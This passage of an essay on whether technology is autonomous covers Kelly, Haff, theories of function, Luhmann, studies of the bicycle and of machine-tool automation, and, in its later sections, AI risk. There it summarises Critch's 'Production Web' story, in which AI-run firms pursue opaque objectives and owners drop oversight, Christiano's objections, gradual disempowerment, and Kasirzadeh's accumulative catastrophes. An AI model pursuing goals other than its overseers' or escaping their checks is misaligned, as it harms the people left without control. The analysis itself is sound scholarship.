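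Kelly also argued that societies hardly ever lose a technology. In *Ratcheting Up Autonomy*, a post on his blog The Technium, he gave four exceptions: the Byzantine weapon called Greek fire, an ancient Greek astronomical calculator, a medical encyclopedia by the Persian physician al-Razi, and guns in Japan. He was wrong about the encyclopedia, since Arabic manuscripts of it survive, including one from 1094, but that mistake, if anything, helps his case. The bigger problem is that people can list only the losses they have heard about, so a short list is weak evidence that losses are rare. Historians know of the calculator, for example, because divers happened to find one in a shipwreck.

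To explain why technology seldom goes backwards, Kelly retold a story by the economist Herbert Simon about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches each have 1,000 parts. Tempus adds one part after another, and if the telephone rings, his unfinished watch falls to pieces. Hora makes stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch, so an interruption undoes only the unit he is working on. If each attempt to add a piece has a one in a hundred chance of being interrupted, Tempus will need about 2.3 million attempts on average to finish a watch, and Hora fewer than 1,200.

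Kelly called this a ratchet, and it explains well how complicated things can accumulate. But a ratchet gives a process a direction by preventing reversals, which requires no goal, and only the watchmakers and their customers in the story want watches.

Kelly thought that self-organisation was the most important source of technology's autonomy, and his evidence was Arthur's simulation with logic circuits. He reported that the same patterns of complex circuits kept appearing, even if one added or removed a few pieces, and he called them inevitable. But the complex circuits failed to appear when Arthur and Polak shortened the list of needs, which they had written themselves. Kelly's other examples of self-organisation include sand dunes, zebra stripes and boiling water, none of which want anything, so self-organisation alone does not show that technology has wants.

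### Functions and the problem of a single case

Philosophers of biology have tried to define when a thing is *for* something. Larry Wright proposed in *Functions* (1973) that X has the function of doing Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, so pumping blood is a function of the heart.

Wright's formula seems to support Haff, since the technosphere feeds people and is still there partly because those people keep it running. But a thing can also help to keep itself going by accident, as in the example Christopher Boorse used to object to the formula in 1976. Gas leaking from a hose knocks out the scientist who would have mended it, so the leak continues. The leak is there because it knocks out the scientist, yet this is obviously not what the leak is for.

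Ruth Millikan's theory avoids this problem by requiring a history of copying. In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), she argued that a thing has a "proper function" if earlier things of its kind had an effect that helps explain why copies of them spread. Hearts meet this condition, but the leak doesn't. Many technologies also meet it. For example, carmakers keep copying disc brakes because disc brakes stop cars.

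The technosphere fails Millikan's test because it has no ancestors of its own kind and has never left copies of itself. *Does the technosphere exist?* (technosphere.blog, 2025) describes how evolutionary economists see technical change as variation, selection and retention, with people merely supplying the mutations. But this selection acts on the technologies inside the technosphere. It can explain what brakes are for, but it doesn't give the whole a purpose, just as selection among trees doesn't give a purpose to the forest.

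Biologists had already debated this about the Gaia hypothesis, James Lovelock and Lynn Margulis's proposal that living things together keep the Earth fit for life. W. Ford Doolittle objected in *Is Nature Really Motherly?* (1981) that natural selection could not have produced such regulation, since the Earth never competed with other planets or had offspring. Andrew Watson and Lovelock responded in 1983 with a model planet called Daisyworld. Dark daisies absorb sunlight and do well in the cold, while pale daisies reflect it and do well in the heat. As the sun brightens, pale daisies replace dark ones, and the temperature stays fairly steady without selection among planets.

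Daisyworld shows that a whole can regulate itself without a history of selection. Haff would need a similar mechanism that pushes the technosphere back when it strays from the conditions it needs, but the feedback he described pushes energy use further in the same direction.

Doolittle later found a partial answer to his own objection. In *Natural Selection Through Survival Alone, and the Possibility of Gaia* (2014), he argued that selection needs neither competition nor reproduction, because things that last longer become more common among the survivors. Suppose 1,000 planets have life, and half of them have a feature that cuts the risk of life dying out from 50 per cent to 10 per cent per billion years. After five billion years, about 295 planets with the feature and 16 without it still have life, so 95 per cent of the survivors have the feature.

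Haff's defenders could use this argument only if there were many technospheres, and nobody knows of more than one. They might instead treat today's technosphere as the survivor of a population of earlier societies, such as Rome and the Maya cities. But that would be Dafoe's competition between societies, which would explain the features of societies rather than those of the technosphere as a whole. Even on Doolittle's planets, survival explains why a stabilising feature is common and may give that feature a function, but it doesn't show that any planet is trying to stay alive.

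Robert Cummins's notion of function in *Functional Analysis* (1975) does not depend on history. A part's function is what it contributes to some ability of the larger system that one wants to explain. Power stations help the technosphere to support eight billion people, so that is one of their functions. Haff's rules of performance and provision make good sense on this reading. But whoever gives the explanation chooses which ability to explain. Someone who wanted to explain how the technosphere warms the planet would say that the function of a coal-fired power station is to emit carbon dioxide. The technosphere itself would have a function only as part of something larger, and there would be no special reason to think that function was survival.

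### Luhmann's systems without a purpose

One can accept Haff's idea of autonomy without accepting his idea of purpose. As Lovasz (2023) reads the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, a system can reproduce itself and be autonomous without serving any purpose. Luhmann held that social systems consist of communications that lead to further communications. In the economy, these communications are payments. A baker can pay the miller because customers have paid her, and the miller can then pay someone else. The economy continues as long as payments lead to more payments, and nobody has to say what it is for. On this account, people are part of the system's environment, whereas Haff treated them as parts of the system itself.

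Luhmann accepted that organisations set goals. In a 1968 book on purpose and rationality in social systems, he treated goals as a way to narrow down what an organisation has to consider. An organisation can therefore replace its goals and carry on. Nokia, for example, started with a pulp mill in 1865 and later made rubber boots, cables and mobile phones.

This fits the evidence better than Haff's rule of agency does, because it accounts for continuity without assuming an aim. But it is harder to apply to technology than to the economy, because one payment leads directly to another, while a lathe produces another lathe only if somebody decides to make one. Anyone who calls technology a self-reproducing system has to say which events reproduce it. If those events are people's decisions to build and buy things, the system may just be the economy.

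The post on technosphere.blog comes close to saying this. It calls human control of the technosphere a delusion, but it traces the technosphere's autonomy to the rise of capitalism, which subjected people's work to rational accounting. That makes autonomy a result of recent history, while Haff derived his rule of agency from the nature of all physical systems. The post also mentions people who resist the technosphere or try to escape it.

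### Human aims and the risk of collapse

Haff's critics objected to the role he gave people. Donges, Lucht and colleagues argued in *The Technosphere in Earth System Analysis* (2017) that his view seems incompatible with the humanistic thinking behind sustainable development, including the United Nations' goals. They also found his picture of the world too static. He had sorted systems into three layers, which were smaller than people, human-sized and much larger. They proposed instead to study networks in which people and technology change each other over time.

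Haff answered in 2023 that a detached, physical view shows which humanistic goals are attainable. This is a fair point about energy, since a hospital can't run without electricity, whatever rights people declare. But it doesn't show that his rules have the standing of physical laws. Unlike the second law of thermodynamics, the rule of impotence has several known exceptions.

Haff also suggested a compromise in which people would support rising energy use and the technosphere would in return direct the energy towards medicine or removing carbon from the air. In practice, governments, companies and voters would have to make and keep any such bargain, and Haff's wording hides their role. Renn warns against this habit of crediting some larger power with agency and then relying on it, which he calls "subject swapping". He accepts that the technosphere organises itself and that most people can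 hardly influence it, but he points out that the structures holding it together can change gradually or break down. He had earlier suggested the name "ergosphere", from the Greek for work, to leave more room for politics. He now keeps Haff's word but wants to redefine it for the same reason. Gaian Systems, which criticises Haff from the standpoint of Gaia theory, also holds that a "humane technosphere" is conceivable and may be achievable.

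Mendes accepts much more of Haff's account and concludes that the technosphere endangers human survival. He cites Haff's estimate that without it the world's population would fall from nearly eight billion to about ten million. He argues that it is using up resources and piling up waste unsustainably, so the people who depend on it face an existential risk, meaning a risk of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of what their lives could have been. A fall to ten million would be a catastrophe but not extinction, and Mendes doesn't show that the survivors could never recover.

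One of his figures is also badly wrong. He says that New York produces 20 million tons of waste a year and that thirty such cities would produce more than a trillion, but thirty times 20 million is 600 million. The general worry doesn't depend on that figure, or on whether the technosphere has a purpose, since people can depend on a system that is wearing out its own supplies whether or not it has one. Mendes himself writes that the technosphere follows a logic of its own, but also that only people can reduce its waste and improve its recycling.

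## The case that people still choose their technology

Haff deliberately viewed technology at a scale too large to show individual decisions. From the 1970s, some sociologists and historians instead studied single machines in detail. They found that people argued over what to build and that some designs lost out even though they worked. Their studies are the best evidence against the idea that technology develops by its own logic.

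### How the bicycle got its shape

In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), Pinch and Bijker applied a method from the sociology of science to machines. Sociologists using this method explain why scientists accepted one theory and rejected another without appealing to which was true. Pinch and Bijker thought historians likewise shouldn't explain a design's success by saying that it worked better, because people first have to agree on what counts as working.

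Their main example was the bicycle. In the 1870s the standard model was the high-wheeler, whose pedals turned the front wheel directly, so a bigger wheel took the rider further with each turn. Scientific American (1973) describes front wheels up to 60 inches across. A wheel that size rolls nearly 16 feet with each turn of the pedals, about as far as a modern bicycle goes with a chain. The rider sat above this wheel and could easily fly over the handlebars.

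Pinch and Bijker's method starts by identifying "relevant social groups", each of which attaches its own meaning to a machine. *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* lists manufacturers, athletic young riders, women cyclists and people who hated cycling among the groups for the high-wheeled bicycle. Young men saw a "macho machine", while women and older men saw a dangerous one. Pinch and Bijker called this interpretative flexibility, and it affected design because each group wanted engineers to solve a different problem. Racers wanted a larger wheel for speed, and nervous riders wanted a lower seat.

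The argument ends when the groups believe their problems are solved, which Pinch and Bijker called closure. Sometimes advertising is enough to persuade them. The makers of the Facile, a somewhat lower high-wheeler, promised "almost absolute safety", whether or not riders were much safer. In other cases a group finds a new use for the same device. John Dunlop offered his air tyre as a cure for vibration, but vibration didn't bother racing cyclists, and many people thought the tyre ugly. Then riders with air tyres began to win races. According to UMSL's *The Social Construction*, the groups agreed on the tyre because it met a "need for speed".

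Pinch and Bijker described the invention of the modern "safety" bicycle as a nineteen-year process, from 1879 to 1898. At the start of that period, an American handbook quoted by The Open University already praised the bicycle's "present state of perfection".

A determinist can reasonably reply that the groups may all have accepted the low bicycle because it was better for all of them, even though they disagreed about what a bicycle was for. Its chain let a small wheel drive the bicycle as fast as a large one, so it was fast enough for racers and safe for other riders. The cycling historian Nick Clayton also accused Pinch and Bijker of using unreliable histories of the bicycle. *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* questions whether their method deals adequately with conflict between groups.

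### Noble on automated machine tools

In *Forces of Production* (2011, first published in 1984), the historian David Noble gave conflict a central place in his account of how American industry came to automate its machine tools, the lathes and milling machines that cut metal into parts. He accepted that energy and matter set limits, but held that within them technology "does not necessitate" and people choose among possibilities. After the Second World War, engineers had two main ways to automate these tools.

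| | Record-playback | Numerical control |
|---|---|---|
| How one makes the tape | A machinist cuts the first part by hand while a tape records the machine's movements | Office staff describe the part in numbers, and a computer works out the movements |
| Main strength | It needs no computer or programmers | It can cut shapes that no machinist could cut by hand |
| Main weakness | It can repeat only what someone has already done | Preparing the tape is slow and expensive |
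| Early backers | A few engineers at General Electric and smaller firms | The US Air Force and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) |

General Electric lost a national strike in 1946. Lemuel Boulware, who became a vice president, reportedly told managers that the employees had got the idea they were in control and that this "must never happen again". That year, two young engineers at the company's Schenectady plant, Lowell Holmes and Lawrence Peaslee, began work on automatic machine tools. They demonstrated record-playback in 1947, and it was accurate to a thousandth of an inch.

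Hardly anyone bought General Electric's record-playback system. Some objections were technical. The system contained about 200 electronic tubes, and its motors added small errors during both recording and playback. General Electric also dealt only with the makers of machine tools, so the small workshops that might have wanted the system probably never heard of it.

Noble thought the biggest obstacle to record-playback was the role it left to skilled workers. Earl Troup, one of the company's engineers, told him that with record-playback "the control of the machine remains with the machinist". Another engineer remembered that managers preferred numerical control because they could sit in their offices, write down what they wanted and tell somebody to do it.

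The Air Force had other reasons. It wanted aircraft panels that required a cutter to move along five axes at once, which no human operator could do, so it paid MIT to develop numerical control. The military spent $62 million on developing it, according to the teaching notes *Social Choice in Machine Design*. By the end of 1955 the Air Force had switched $100 million worth of orders to numerical control. It also bought more than a hundred machines for aircraft builders to test at public expense, though a manager in the trade recalled that none of these builders had any confidence in the idea. Manufacturers took up numerical control because they now had a guaranteed customer.

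Thomas Edwards, who monitored the MIT project for the Air Force, argued in 1951 for recording movements instead. He pointed out that MIT's method needed 15,000 commands a minute and a high-speed computer to produce them. But the Air Force was already paying for MIT's Whirlwind computer, and MIT's engineers wanted to find more uses for digital techniques. Edwards eventually left in frustration.

The clearest case in the book comes from Ford in the late 1960s. Ralph Kuhn, a supervisor, devised a simplified form of numerical programming and taught it to two machinists in a few hours. They programmed three typical parts in a quarter of the time Ford's computer office took and at a fifth of the cost. The shop used Kuhn's method for a year and a half. As contract negotiations approached, the union insisted that workers keep the programming, and Ford ordered Kuhn to stop.

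Ford's managers chose between two methods and gave up the cheaper one, although Ellul denied that engineers really choose between a more and a less efficient method. Perhaps the managers expected a stronger union to cost them more than they would save on tapes. If so, their idea of efficiency already included their interest in weakening the union, as Noble claimed. The test was small, though, and Noble tells the story largely from Kuhn's side.

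Batch size helps explain why numerical control could suit the Air Force better than it suited Ford. Suppose a tape costs $1,000 from the computer office and $200 from the shop floor, the same ratio as in Kuhn's test. An aircraft builder who cuts 400 identical panels with one tape would save only $2 a panel by getting the tape from the shop floor. Ford often made a tape to cut a single die, so it would save $800 on that die.

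### What historians dispute in Noble's account

*David F. Noble* (2011), an obituary in the journal *Technology and Culture*, describes a sharply divided reception of his work. The labour historian David Brody sympathised with Noble's thesis about control of the shop floor but thought his dogmatism harmed it. Brody also saw a gap between what the military and corporate industry each wanted. The historian Merritt Roe Smith admired the research but complained that Noble neglected basic chronology and ignored economic explanations of innovation. The business historian Alfred Chandler had criticised one of Noble's earlier books for failing to separate what a technology requires from what capitalism requires.

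Smith's complaint about chronology has some basis. Noble quotes a General Electric manager who recalled that the company stopped promoting record-playback after accepting a large order for numerical control in 1949. But MIT didn't demonstrate its numerically controlled machine until 1952, and General Electric was still selling record-playback in 1950. Noble also acknowledged that the Air Force had destroyed records he needed. Much of his evidence about motives therefore consists of what people remembered some thirty years later.

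His own chapter on record-playback also contains a counterexample. The method succeeded in industrial robots, which General Motors began to buy in 1961. Workers programmed them by guiding the arm through its movements. So managers didn't reject every machine that workers could program, at least when the alternative was too difficult.

Others questioned how far numerical control harmed workers. Kuttner, the president of a tool and die firm, wrote in an exchange with the reviewer James Fallows that aerospace companies owned fewer than 10 per cent of these machines. He thought they mostly served small workshops, where they raised the level of skill. Kuttner was hardly neutral, but Fallows, who praised Noble's history of the machines, also doubted that automation almost inevitably takes skill away from workers.

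*Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing*, an economic study covering 1970 to 2010, found that industries more exposed to computerised tools raised labour productivity and cut production jobs. It also found that union members were shielded from the job losses. This is good evidence that the machines eventually paid off. But nobody spent $62 million on record-playback, so we can't tell how well it would have done with the same support.

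Noble makes a strong case that cost alone doesn't explain the choice of numerical control in the 1950s. His claim about managers' motives is well supported for Ford, plausible for General Electric, and weaker for the Air Force, which needed parts that record-playback couldn't make.

### Feenberg on designs that technical requirements leave open

These studies share a general claim that technical requirements allow several designs, so people could have ended up with a different one. Klein and Kleinman describe this as underdetermination in *The Social Construction of Technology*. The philosopher Andrew Feenberg turned the claim into a political theory of technology. In *Critical Constructivism*, he names Marxist studies of labour, Heidegger's philosophy and sociological research on technology among the theory's sources.

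Feenberg argued that a device has to work and be affordable, but that more than one design usually meets both conditions. The choice among those designs can't be made on technical grounds, so it depends on the interests and beliefs of influential people. Engineers then write the result into their standards, and later generations take it for a purely technical fact. He called such a standard a technical code.

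In *Questioning Technology* (1999), he illustrated this with American steamboat boilers. Explosions killed thousands in the first half of the nineteenth century. Engineers knew that thicker walls and safety valves would help, but owners didn't want to pay for them, and passengers kept buying tickets. In 1852 Congress imposed stricter safety rules, and deaths fell. Engineers today regard such precautions as part of what a boiler is and don't weigh them against the owner's profit.

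Feenberg can therefore reply to Ellul while still accepting the substantivist claim that technologies embody values. His reply is that people can replace those values and redesign the machines. Engineers pursue efficiency only among designs that the law and custom of the time allow.

People have more freedom to choose in some cases than in others. No law could have made a thin boiler safe at high pressure, and a society that wants air travel has limited choice over the shape of wings. Noble gives a case that falls in between. The Japanese adopted numerical control, as American firms did, but chose a different kind. By 1972, 90 per cent of Japanese numerically controlled machines used a simpler and cheaper design than the one American firms had inherited from MIT.

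### Vaccari on technology as the subject of history

Even if people make these choices, they often talk as if technology acted on its own. Vaccari (2020), in *Neosubstantivism as Cosmotechnics*, collects everyday examples such as "Technology will change the way we live". He argues that such language hides "the real forces at work behind technological change". He calls the outlook neosubstantivism because it revives Ellul's picture of autonomous technology but usually welcomes what Ellul feared.

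Vaccari mainly criticizes the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicts a "Singularity" in which technical progress becomes so fast that people merge with their machines. Kurzweil presents this as a continuation of biological evolution. Vaccari replies that a few powerful people, most of them men, manage innovation through commercial ownership. He thinks that describing innovation as a natural process keeps investors optimistic, supports the case for deregulation, and teaches everyone else to wait. He makes a similar complaint about Kelly's technium, and some critics of AI takeover scenarios raise related objections.

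The history of machine tools shows why it matters who or what is the subject of a sentence. "Numerical control transformed the machine shop" makes the change sound like a natural event. Readers who are told that the Air Force bought the machines and Ford told Kuhn to stop can ask whether the Air Force and Ford should have done so.

However, a belief can suit powerful people and still be true. Ellul's version didn't flatter them, since he expected technique to crush capitalism. Vaccari also qualifies his claim by adding "to the extent that technology can be 'managed'". The philosopher he recommends as an alternative, Gilbert Simondon, believed that technical objects develop partly according to their own norms, which markets often obstruct. So Vaccari doesn't think people can make technology into whatever they like.

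### Winner's reply

Winner criticised the constructivists in a talk at a 1991 conference in Puerto Rico. *The Evaluative Relevance of Social Studies of Technology* (Aibar, 1996) calls the talk "somewhat provocative". Winner published it in 1993 as *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty*. He respected the detail of the constructivists' case studies but objected that the constructivists explained where a machine came from and then lost interest in what it did to people's lives.

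He also asked who decides which social groups are relevant. A researcher who looks for people with a recorded opinion about a machine will miss those who never had a chance to form one. Noble didn't make this mistake, but his book contains a good example of how it could happen. Holmes recalled that his team never told the union about record-playback, so in 1947 the machinists of Schenectady had no view of a device that might have changed their jobs. A study limited to the groups that argued over it would have left them out.

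Winner also objected that the groups in a case study may bargain on terms set by something larger, such as class or the technological dynamics that Ellul described. He added that sociologists who report every group's interpretation without preferring any may end up with nothing to say about whether the result was good. This last objection hardly applies to Noble or Feenberg, who took sides openly. Brey's *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology* lists Feenberg among the philosophers who tried to use constructivist ideas and Winner among those who criticised them.

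### Choices and their sum

People who think technology is autonomous have to give up the claim that efficiency, or some inner logic, determines each design. They should also name the people who chose a design when those people are known, as they are for machine tools.

Constructivists have to concede that their case studies don't show that anyone controls technology as a whole. Somebody made each decision, but it doesn't follow that any one person made all of them.

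Suppose that 1,000 firms each train three apprentice machinists a year. Each firm then buys automatic machines and cuts back to one apprentice, expecting to hire experienced workers from the others. The country now trains 1,000 machinists a year instead of 3,000, and twenty years later every firm is short of them. Each firm had a real choice, but a single firm that kept all three apprentices would have raised the total only from 1,000 to 1,002. In Chin and colleagues' terms, each firm controlled its own training but not the national supply.

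Closure also makes later choices harder, much as lock-in does. Hughes's "momentum" allows for both early choice and later commitment, so it falls between the two sides.

Still, firms acting together, or a government, may be able to control an outcome that no single firm can. A levy on firms that train too few apprentices could restore the supply of machinists, much as Congress made steamboat boilers safer when neither passengers nor owners would do it alone. But persuading Americans to do without steamboats would have been much harder than making the boats safer.

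## AI risk that does not depend on any AI system's goals

Each firm that cut back on apprentices acted in its own interest, and together they caused a shortage that none of them wanted. Some AI researchers fear a similar but much larger outcome, in which people lose control of their economy and government because firms and officials hand over work to AI systems, one sensible step at a time. This could happen without any AI system trying to take power, so the concern differs from the better-known argument that power would be useful to an AI system with almost any goal.

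### Critch's agent-agnostic processes

The AI researcher Andrew Critch described one version of this risk in a 2021 post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. He used "robust agent-agnostic process" to mean a process that tends to run its course regardless of which agents carry out its steps.

Critch's everyday example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one of them stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and she hurries to catch up. It is agent-agnostic because it hardly matters who walks in front, since whoever is there picks the way and the rest follow. Critch noticed the odd consequence that if you want to keep one person away from the restaurant, it may be easier to talk the whole group out of going.

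He then told a story about a "Production Web". Technology companies sell software that advises managers and soon does nearly all their work. Firms that don't use it fall behind. The most automated firms in construction, materials and utilities begin to trade mainly with one another, and robotic factories supply whatever they need. Within a few years most of these firms have replaced their human workers, with generous payouts. People enjoy plenty of cheap goods, so it is hard to prove in court that the firms have harmed anyone. By the time everyone agrees that the firms no longer serve human interests, people depend on them too much to shut them down. The firms eventually use up things people need but machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

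Critch told the story in several versions, three of which differ as follows.

| | Version 1a | Version 1b | Version 1c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI takes over first | Management | Software engineering | Management |
| Banks | Firms abandon them because they are too slow | As in 1a | Some banks automate and keep the firms' business |
| Governments | They lose the paper trail they need to audit the firms | As in 1a | They demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom and the others relax theirs or fall behind |
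| Ending | People lose control and die out | The same | The same |

The three versions explain the idea well, but they aren't evidence that the ending is hard to avoid, since Critch wrote the same ending each time. The restaurant example is also more benign than the Production Web, because the walkers all want to arrive, so a straggler hurries. Nobody in the Production Web wants the ending. Its robustness comes from selection, as in Dafoe's account of competing societies, because a firm that falls behind loses its customers to a faster one.

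### Competitive pressure as a control loop

Critch thought a robust process probably has some control loop that keeps it going. In the Production Web, the loop is the competitive pressure to produce. A firm that keeps its human managers is slower than its automated rivals, so it loses business to them and they grow. The same thing then happens with engineers and bankers. Someone who understands this pressure can predict that automation will spread, even if they don't know which jobs will go first. The firms are much like the two traders who each bought a faster data link and ended up poorer.

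A thermostat measures temperature, but nothing in this loop measures how automated the economy is; customers compare prices and investors compare profits. Critch declined to call such processes agents because he thought doing so would cause more confusion than it was worth. For readers who wanted to call them agents anyway, he offered an informal test. A process would be an agent if its boundary cut across those of the agents that carry it out, and if it tended to keep working when someone interfered with one of them. This test is weak, since the walk to the restaurant seems to pass it.

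Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, attribute agency to whole systems more readily. They argue that fairly simple AI agents can produce a collective agency by interacting with one another, with people and with their surroundings. But they require that an agent act towards an objective, represent how its actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. Competitive pressure does not meet these requirements, because it contains no representation of what automation leads to. A group of AI systems that shared plans might meet them, but the scenario would then include an agent with a goal.

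Critch described two ways to explain the disaster. In the first, many agents brought it about together, and none of them was mainly responsible. In the second, competition to produce led to processes that shut people out. He compared these explanations to chemistry and biology, which both describe the human body. The first suggests giving every AI system and company strong enough preferences against human extinction. The second suggests reducing competition to a tolerable level and finding more cooperative ways for firms to deal with one another. Critch wanted to do both, though he admitted that defining a tolerable level needed more work. He also thought some agent-agnostic processes were good, such as a market in which regulators compete to find better ways to control AI risks.

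He used a story about war to show that keeping a person in charge of a step may change little. Two countries deter each other by threatening all-out retaliation. In one version, a computer retaliates automatically after a false alarm. In the other, the computer gives a false alarm to officials, who follow their instructions to retaliate. Better detectors would make false alarms rarer, but each country would still rely on the threat.

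### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want), objected in the comments on the post that competition explains why firms produce a lot but not why their owners get nothing out of it. He argued that a firm whose AI managers were aligned with its shareholders could produce just as efficiently and then spend the proceeds as the shareholders wished. Shareholders need drinking water too, so they would have reason to protect it. He asked why an aligned chief executive wouldn't explain to the board where things were heading.

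Critch answered that the board would have given up such meetings. At first the automated chief executive checks in regularly and the board corrects it. But the meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to carry on without meeting, even if it warns that its decisions will suit the board less well. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but the boards fail to agree to stop.

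Critch also treated alignment as a matter of degree, because tiny shortfalls build up over many decisions. If each of 10,000 decisions independently has a 99.99 per cent chance of being what the board wanted, the chance that all of them are is only about 37 per cent. These shortfalls matter most when nobody can undo the bad decisions, which gives the board a good reason to keep meeting.

Christiano replied that a system that satisfies its owners with each decision while drifting away from what they want is a standard example of misalignment. He also doubted that firms gain much by neglecting people. Suppose everyone else saves 99 per cent of their income and you save 95 per cent, so you spend five times as much of each dollar earned. Christiano estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, your share of it would have fallen by about half. If wealth grows at a rate proportional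 to the share of income saved, the loss is just under a third, which strengthens his argument.

Another commenter, Carl Shulman, argued that a handful of powerful governments could force a slowdown, and would want to if honest AI advisers told them the process would kill them. Critch was less hopeful. He guessed that there was at least a 10 per cent chance that competing cultures would give up control of their technology until humanity died out this century, and about a 3 per cent chance that a single agent would take over the world.

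Christiano seems to be right about the story as Critch wrote it. In the post, the firms' true objectives are opaque networks of parameters that training shaped for productive business, so the AI systems do pursue something other than what their owners want. But Critch also answers that competition can lead owners to accept less checking than they would like, which could happen even if the systems were obedient. Obedient systems could then do a lot of damage, because nobody would notice in time that their instructions were bad.

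Christiano thought people could lose control gradually. In the first part of his essay *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), he argued that machine learning improves people's ability to get what they can measure more than their ability to get what they care about. For example, a police force might use it to reduce reported crimes without making anyone safer. As machine learning systems came to run more of society, people would find it harder to notice the gap between what was measured and what they cared about, or to do anything about it.

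### How institutions could stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, start from a more basic question, which is why economies and governments serve people at all. One reason they give is that people steer institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. The other is that institutions have to look after people to some extent because they can't run without human labour and thought. You can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want to earn a living, and you can pay for it because someone pays you for your own work. In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of GDP. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason is easy to overlook because no one has seen an economy that didn't need human labour and thought.

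AI could take this support away. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to other tasks. If AI systems can do almost all mental work better and more cheaply, workers may have few tasks left to move to. Firms would pay less in wages, so people would have less money to spend and less influence over what firms make. People would also have less reason to train for years in a skill they expect AI to take over, and the resulting shortage of skilled workers would give firms more reason to automate.

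Economic growth could hide the change. In an invented example, people spend $90 billion a year and AI-run firms spend $10 billion on data centres and machines. If people's spending grows by 2 per cent a year and the firms' by 10 per cent, after thirty years people will spend about $163 billion and the firms about $174 billion. People will be 81 per cent better off, but their share of spending will have fallen from 90 per cent to 48 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In their more extreme case, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities.

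Governments have needed people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this need helped make states more responsive to their citizens. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, so even a dictator has to keep enough of them loyal. A government that lived on taxes from AI firms and kept order with machines would need much less from its citizens. The paper compares such a government to oil-rich states whose rulers don't depend on taxpayers and can buy the support of the army and the elite.

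Culture has depended on people too, because ideas survived only if people passed them on. A belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. This limit would weaken if AI systems wrote and spread much of what people read. The paper gives a small example from early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved as a moody character called Sydney. Conversations that users posted online ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out a similar character in models from other companies.

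Kulveit and colleagues argue that these institutions may not correct one another. If AI took most jobs, the state could tax AI firms and pay everyone an income, but people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Firms could also use their growing profits to influence laws and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades.

The argument about the state is the easiest to compare with history. Norway was already a democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it has remained one. Pensioners do little paid work, but politicians court them because they vote. Both cases suggest that voters can keep their influence when the government doesn't need their labour or taxes. But Norway still needs workers and soldiers, and pensioners have children who work. No state has yet managed without human labour, so we can't learn from history how much influence voters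 would have in one that did.

Chin and colleagues take up this account when they discuss control at the scale of humanity, which has no central authority and no control loop that anyone designed. They write that loss of control at this scale can consist of many local decisions to delegate, each of which may be rational.

### Whether an institution can be misaligned

Kulveit and colleagues say that economies and states could become "misaligned", a word that AI researchers normally use for systems with goals. But they define alignment as the degree to which a system satisfies what people want. By this definition, a bus timetable is misaligned if the last bus leaves ten minutes before the last train arrives, even though a timetable has no goals. So calling an economy or state misaligned doesn't in itself imply that it has goals.

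Kulveit and colleagues also write that states might become "self-serving entities" that optimise for their own survival and power, which attributes goals to the state itself. If people still run the state, this could be a claim about ministers who want to stay in office and officials who want bigger budgets. If AI systems run it, someone must have given them targets, such as preventing unrest, which they pursue more thoroughly than human officials did. Those systems must be capable and follow instructions, but they do not need aims that nobody gave them. Kulveit and colleagues say explicitly that institutions can drift away from human interests while each AI system follows its local instructions. Their argument therefore depends less than Critch's story does on AI systems having the wrong objectives.

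### Kasirzadeh on accumulating damage

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" catastrophes, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, from "accumulative" ones. In the accumulative kind, smaller harms from AI gradually weaken a society's institutions until a shock that the society could once have survived causes its sudden collapse.

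Suppose the courts, the press and the next election could each stop a government from seizing unlimited power, and each has a 10 per cent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a thousand. If years of fake evidence, surveillance and propaganda raise each chance to 50 per cent, all three fail one time in eight, so an equally strong attempt to seize power is 125 times as likely to succeed. Kasirzadeh thinks institutions also weaken one another, which would increase the danger.

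Her main illustration is a scenario set in 2040. Deepfakes have made public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to handle. She presents this as a thought experiment, so it shows how a collapse could happen but not how likely it is.

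Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose their influence without any collapse, while shops stay full and trains run on time. This may be harder to notice than the path Kasirzadeh describes, where unemployment and cyberattacks would give plenty of warning.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Kasirzadeh writes that a small trading error can set off a chain of automated responses in financial markets. In the Flash Crash of 2010, for example, the Dow Jones Industrial Average suddenly fell by nearly 1,000 points in the afternoon, then rebounded quickly and closed 348 points down, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

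That September, two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published a joint report on the crash. It traced the crash to an investment firm that decided to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, to protect itself against a fall in share prices. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the firm's program sold at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and finished within 20 minutes.

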